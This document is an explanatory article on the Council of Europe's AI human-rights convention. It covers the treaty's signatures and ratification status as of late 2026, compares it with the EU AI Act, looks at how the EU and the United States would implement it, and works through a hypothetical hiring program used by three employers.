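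Eleven more states have signed since the signing in Vilnius. Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025, the same day the United States and the United Kingdom declined to endorse the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists the others as Montenegro, Liechtenstein, Switzerland, Ukraine, Uruguay, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania. Albania's signature in June 2026 brought the total to 21, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

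Coverage is therefore wide in Europe, where only four of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU (Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey) have not signed. It is less complete elsewhere. Six of the eleven non-member states that took part in the negotiations, including Australia and Mexico, have not signed so far.

### Why the treaty is not yet in force

In early December 2026, the Convention had two of the five ratifications it needs, and at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe members. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). On 28 October, Bosnia and Herzegovina became the first Council of Europe member state to ratify (Council of Europe, *Recent Changes for Treaties*, 2026). The Council of Europe reported no further action on the treaty in November.

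The convention needs three more ratifications, at least two of them from Council of Europe member states. Even if all three arrived before the end of December 2026, the waiting period would delay entry into force until 1 April 2027. A later start is more likely. The Swiss government, for example, decided in 2025 to ratify but planned to spend until the end of 2026 preparing the necessary legislation for public consultation.

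The EU took about twenty months to get from signature to ratification. The Commission proposed ratification in June 2025, and the European Parliament consented on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The vote cleared ratification, since the EU had signed eighteen months earlier, but European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the European Parliament's *Parliament backs EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) both describe it as consent to the EU's "signature".

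Hoxtell expects the Convention's value to depend partly on ratifications beyond Europe, and there are none yet. The Convention will bind only the states and organisations that ratify it, although the R Street Institute's *Five promising cybersecurity measures from the first-ever international AI treaty* calls it a "universal legal standard".

### A treaty for governments and a law for companies

The Convention and the AI Act both cover AI that can harm people's rights, and both require more where the risk is greater. They bind different parties, as Haynes Boone's *New Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* points out, and the Act is far more detailed.

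| | The Convention | The AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | States and the EU, through their own laws and policies | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU |
| Length | 36 articles | 113 articles and 13 annexes |
| Banned uses | None, but each party must consider whether to ban any | A fixed list, including social scoring and most emotion recognition at work |
| Supervision | A domestic oversight body and reports to the other parties | National authorities, with the Commission supervising general-purpose models |
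| Largest fine | None | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

The AI Act sorts systems by what people use them for. It bans some uses and classes others as "high-risk", such as hiring, exam marking and credit scoring. The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. Chatbots and generated images are mostly subject to lighter duties to tell people that AI is involved, and the Act imposes almost no duties on many other systems. Separate rules apply to developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots.

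For high-risk systems, the Act is stricter than the Convention. For example, it requires suppliers to test their systems and state their accuracy, while the Convention requires only "appropriate" measures on reliability.

The comparison is less clear for systems that the Act does not list. AI that a health insurer uses to set premiums is on the high-risk list, but AI used to reject claims generally isn't. The Convention's duties on documentation and complaints depend on whether a system significantly affects human rights, and a refusal to pay for treatment could well affect them that much. In that case the EU would have to rely on other law, such as its data protection rules on automated decisions.

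### How the EU will carry out the Convention

The EU planned from the beginning to use the AI Act to meet its obligations under the Convention. According to Hoxtell, Commission officials deliberately slowed the treaty talks until EU governments gave them a mandate in November 2022, while the Act was still at a critical stage. The officials knew that complying with the Act would satisfy those obligations, and this guided their whole negotiating position. Because a looser treaty could not weaken the rules inside the EU, they could also accept flexible wording in return for more signatures.

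The EU formalized the treaty's link to the AI Act when it ratified. In its declaration on private companies, reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database, it undertakes to apply Chapters II to VI, which contain the treaty's main duties, "through the implementation of" the AI Act. It adds that other EU law "may also apply". That other law will have to cover cases like the insurance claim.

Only two other signatories had filed such declarations by late October 2026. Norway chose the main duties when it signed, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures", even though it is an EU candidate and would have to adopt the AI Act if it joined. Bosnia and Herzegovina had filed nothing by then, so its declaration was due when it ratified a few days later.

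A separate clause in the treaty text sent to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe has parties that are EU members apply EU rules "in their mutual relations". If France and Italy were both parties and disagreed about an AI product sold across their border, they would settle the matter under the AI Act rather than the Convention. They would still have to apply the Convention in full with countries outside the EU, such as Japan, and they could not use EU rules to defeat its purpose.

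Critics of such clauses worry that they let EU countries exempt themselves from a treaty. The risk seems small here, partly because the EU rules are mostly stricter and partly because the clause applies to almost no one. It covers parties that are EU members, and at present the only prospective party from the EU side is the EU itself.

Ratification gives the Convention one advantage inside the EU that it lacks elsewhere. Agreements the EU concludes become part of EU law once in force and rank above ordinary legislation, so the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Convention and should read the AI Act consistently with it. But the court is unlikely to strike down EU legislation for breaching the Convention, because it normally does so only when a treaty's terms are precise and unconditional, and wording such as "as appropriate" is neither.

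### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The EU relies on the AI Act to meet its treaty duties, so any change to the Act could affect how well it meets them. The Commission proposed several changes to the Act in November 2025 as part of its digital omnibus. MacCarthy and Propp consider the omnibus's changes modest, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

"Modest" is a fair description of the proposal, which leaves the list of high-risk uses and the bans largely unchanged. Suppliers working in a high-risk field would no longer have to register a system in an EU database if they conclude that the particular system is not high-risk. Outsiders would find it harder to check those conclusions, which is in slight tension with the Convention's principle of transparency, though the treaty does not require a public register.

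Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed delaying them until technical standards and guidance were ready, but no later than 2 December 2027. If the Convention entered into force on 1 April 2027 and the high-risk duties started on the latest possible date, the EU would be bound by the treaty for eight months before its main means of implementing it was fully in effect. This would probably not be a breach, because the EU could point to data protection and equality law in the meantime and the Convention sets no deadline for particular safeguards. But the delay would weaken the claim that the AI Act already does everything the treaty requires.

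MacCarthy and Propp argue more broadly that the EU is turning away from protective regulation. If so, this may also matter for the Convention. European negotiators accepted a flexible treaty because they had strict rules at home. If the EU continues to loosen those rules, the treaty's general duties, which are not very demanding, will become more important as a minimum standard.

### What the United States took on

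By signing, the United States took on only the duty not to defeat the Convention's purpose. That rule appears in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which the United States has signed but never ratified, although the State Department treats much of it as customary law. Few ordinary decisions about AI would breach this duty. For example, the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and a state that has only signed a treaty is free to change policies that ratification would require it to keep.

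A government can also end this duty by making clear that it does not intend to join the treaty. The Bush administration did so in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, and President Trump did the same in 2019 with the Arms Trade Treaty. The United States seems to have taken no such step with the AI Convention. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database still listed the American signature, with no ratification, declaration or renunciation.

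Ratification under Trump is nevertheless very unlikely. In January 2026 he ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. A later president could use any of three routes:

- The Senate could consent, which takes 67 votes if every senator is present. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention went this way.
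- Both houses of Congress could approve the Convention by ordinary majorities, as they usually do with trade agreements.
- The president could accept it alone if existing law already allowed the government to meet every duty. President Obama joined the Minamata Convention on mercury pollution like this in 2013.

The option of taking "other appropriate measures" for private companies makes the last route easier to defend, since the United States might not need a new statute. But senators would probably object if a president bypassed them on a human rights treaty, and the next president could withdraw just as easily.

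The United States could reduce its commitment further by using the reservation for federal states, as it did with a similar one in the cybercrime convention. The federal government would still be fully bound, but for matters under the states' control it would only have to tell the states about the relevant provisions, give a favourable opinion and encourage them to act. Even this would conflict with current policy, since in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

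### One hiring program and three employers

Suppose a retailer in Lyon, a retailer in Chicago and a US federal agency all buy the same program to rank job applicants by their CVs. The program marks people down for gaps in employment, which puts many mothers at a disadvantage. The Convention does not directly bind any of the three employers.

Under the AI Act's high-risk rules, once they apply, the supplier of the Lyon retailer's program must check it for this kind of bias before selling it. The retailer must assign trained staff to oversee the program, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the program. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the program's role in the decision and complain to a national authority. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. French and EU equality law already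 prohibits indirect discrimination against women.

The Convention adds almost nothing to this in practice. Its main effect would be to make the EU answerable to other parties if it later removed these protections. Those parties could raise the matter at the Conference of the Parties.

Federal civil rights law prohibits a retailer in Chicago from using hiring methods that disproportionately exclude women without a business justification, though in April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority. Since January 2026, Illinois law has also barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and required them to tell applicants when they use it. An applicant can rely on these laws whether or not the United States joins the Convention.

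Ratification might not change her position. The United States could choose "other appropriate measures" and cite its existing laws, which fits Hoxtell's finding that American companies expected no new rules from the treaty. The AI Act could affect this retailer more than the Convention would. If the retailer used the program to choose staff for a shop in Paris, the Act's hiring rules would apply even though the company is American.

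The federal agency is in a different position because governments must apply the Convention to public bodies. If the United States ratified it, the government would have to ensure that the agency assessed the program's risks, documented how the program worked and gave rejected applicants an effective way to complain. The same would apply to a contractor running the program for the agency.

Much of this is already federal policy. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, assess its effects, monitor it and offer people a way to appeal. A program that largely decides who gets a job would normally qualify as high-impact.

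Ratification would add some permanence. A president can replace a budget office memorandum at any time, and Trump's replaced one from the Biden administration. The treaty's duties would continue until the United States formally withdrew. Even so, a rejected applicant probably couldn't sue the agency under the Convention, because it requires governments to adopt measures and doesn't itself create a claim that an American court could enforce.
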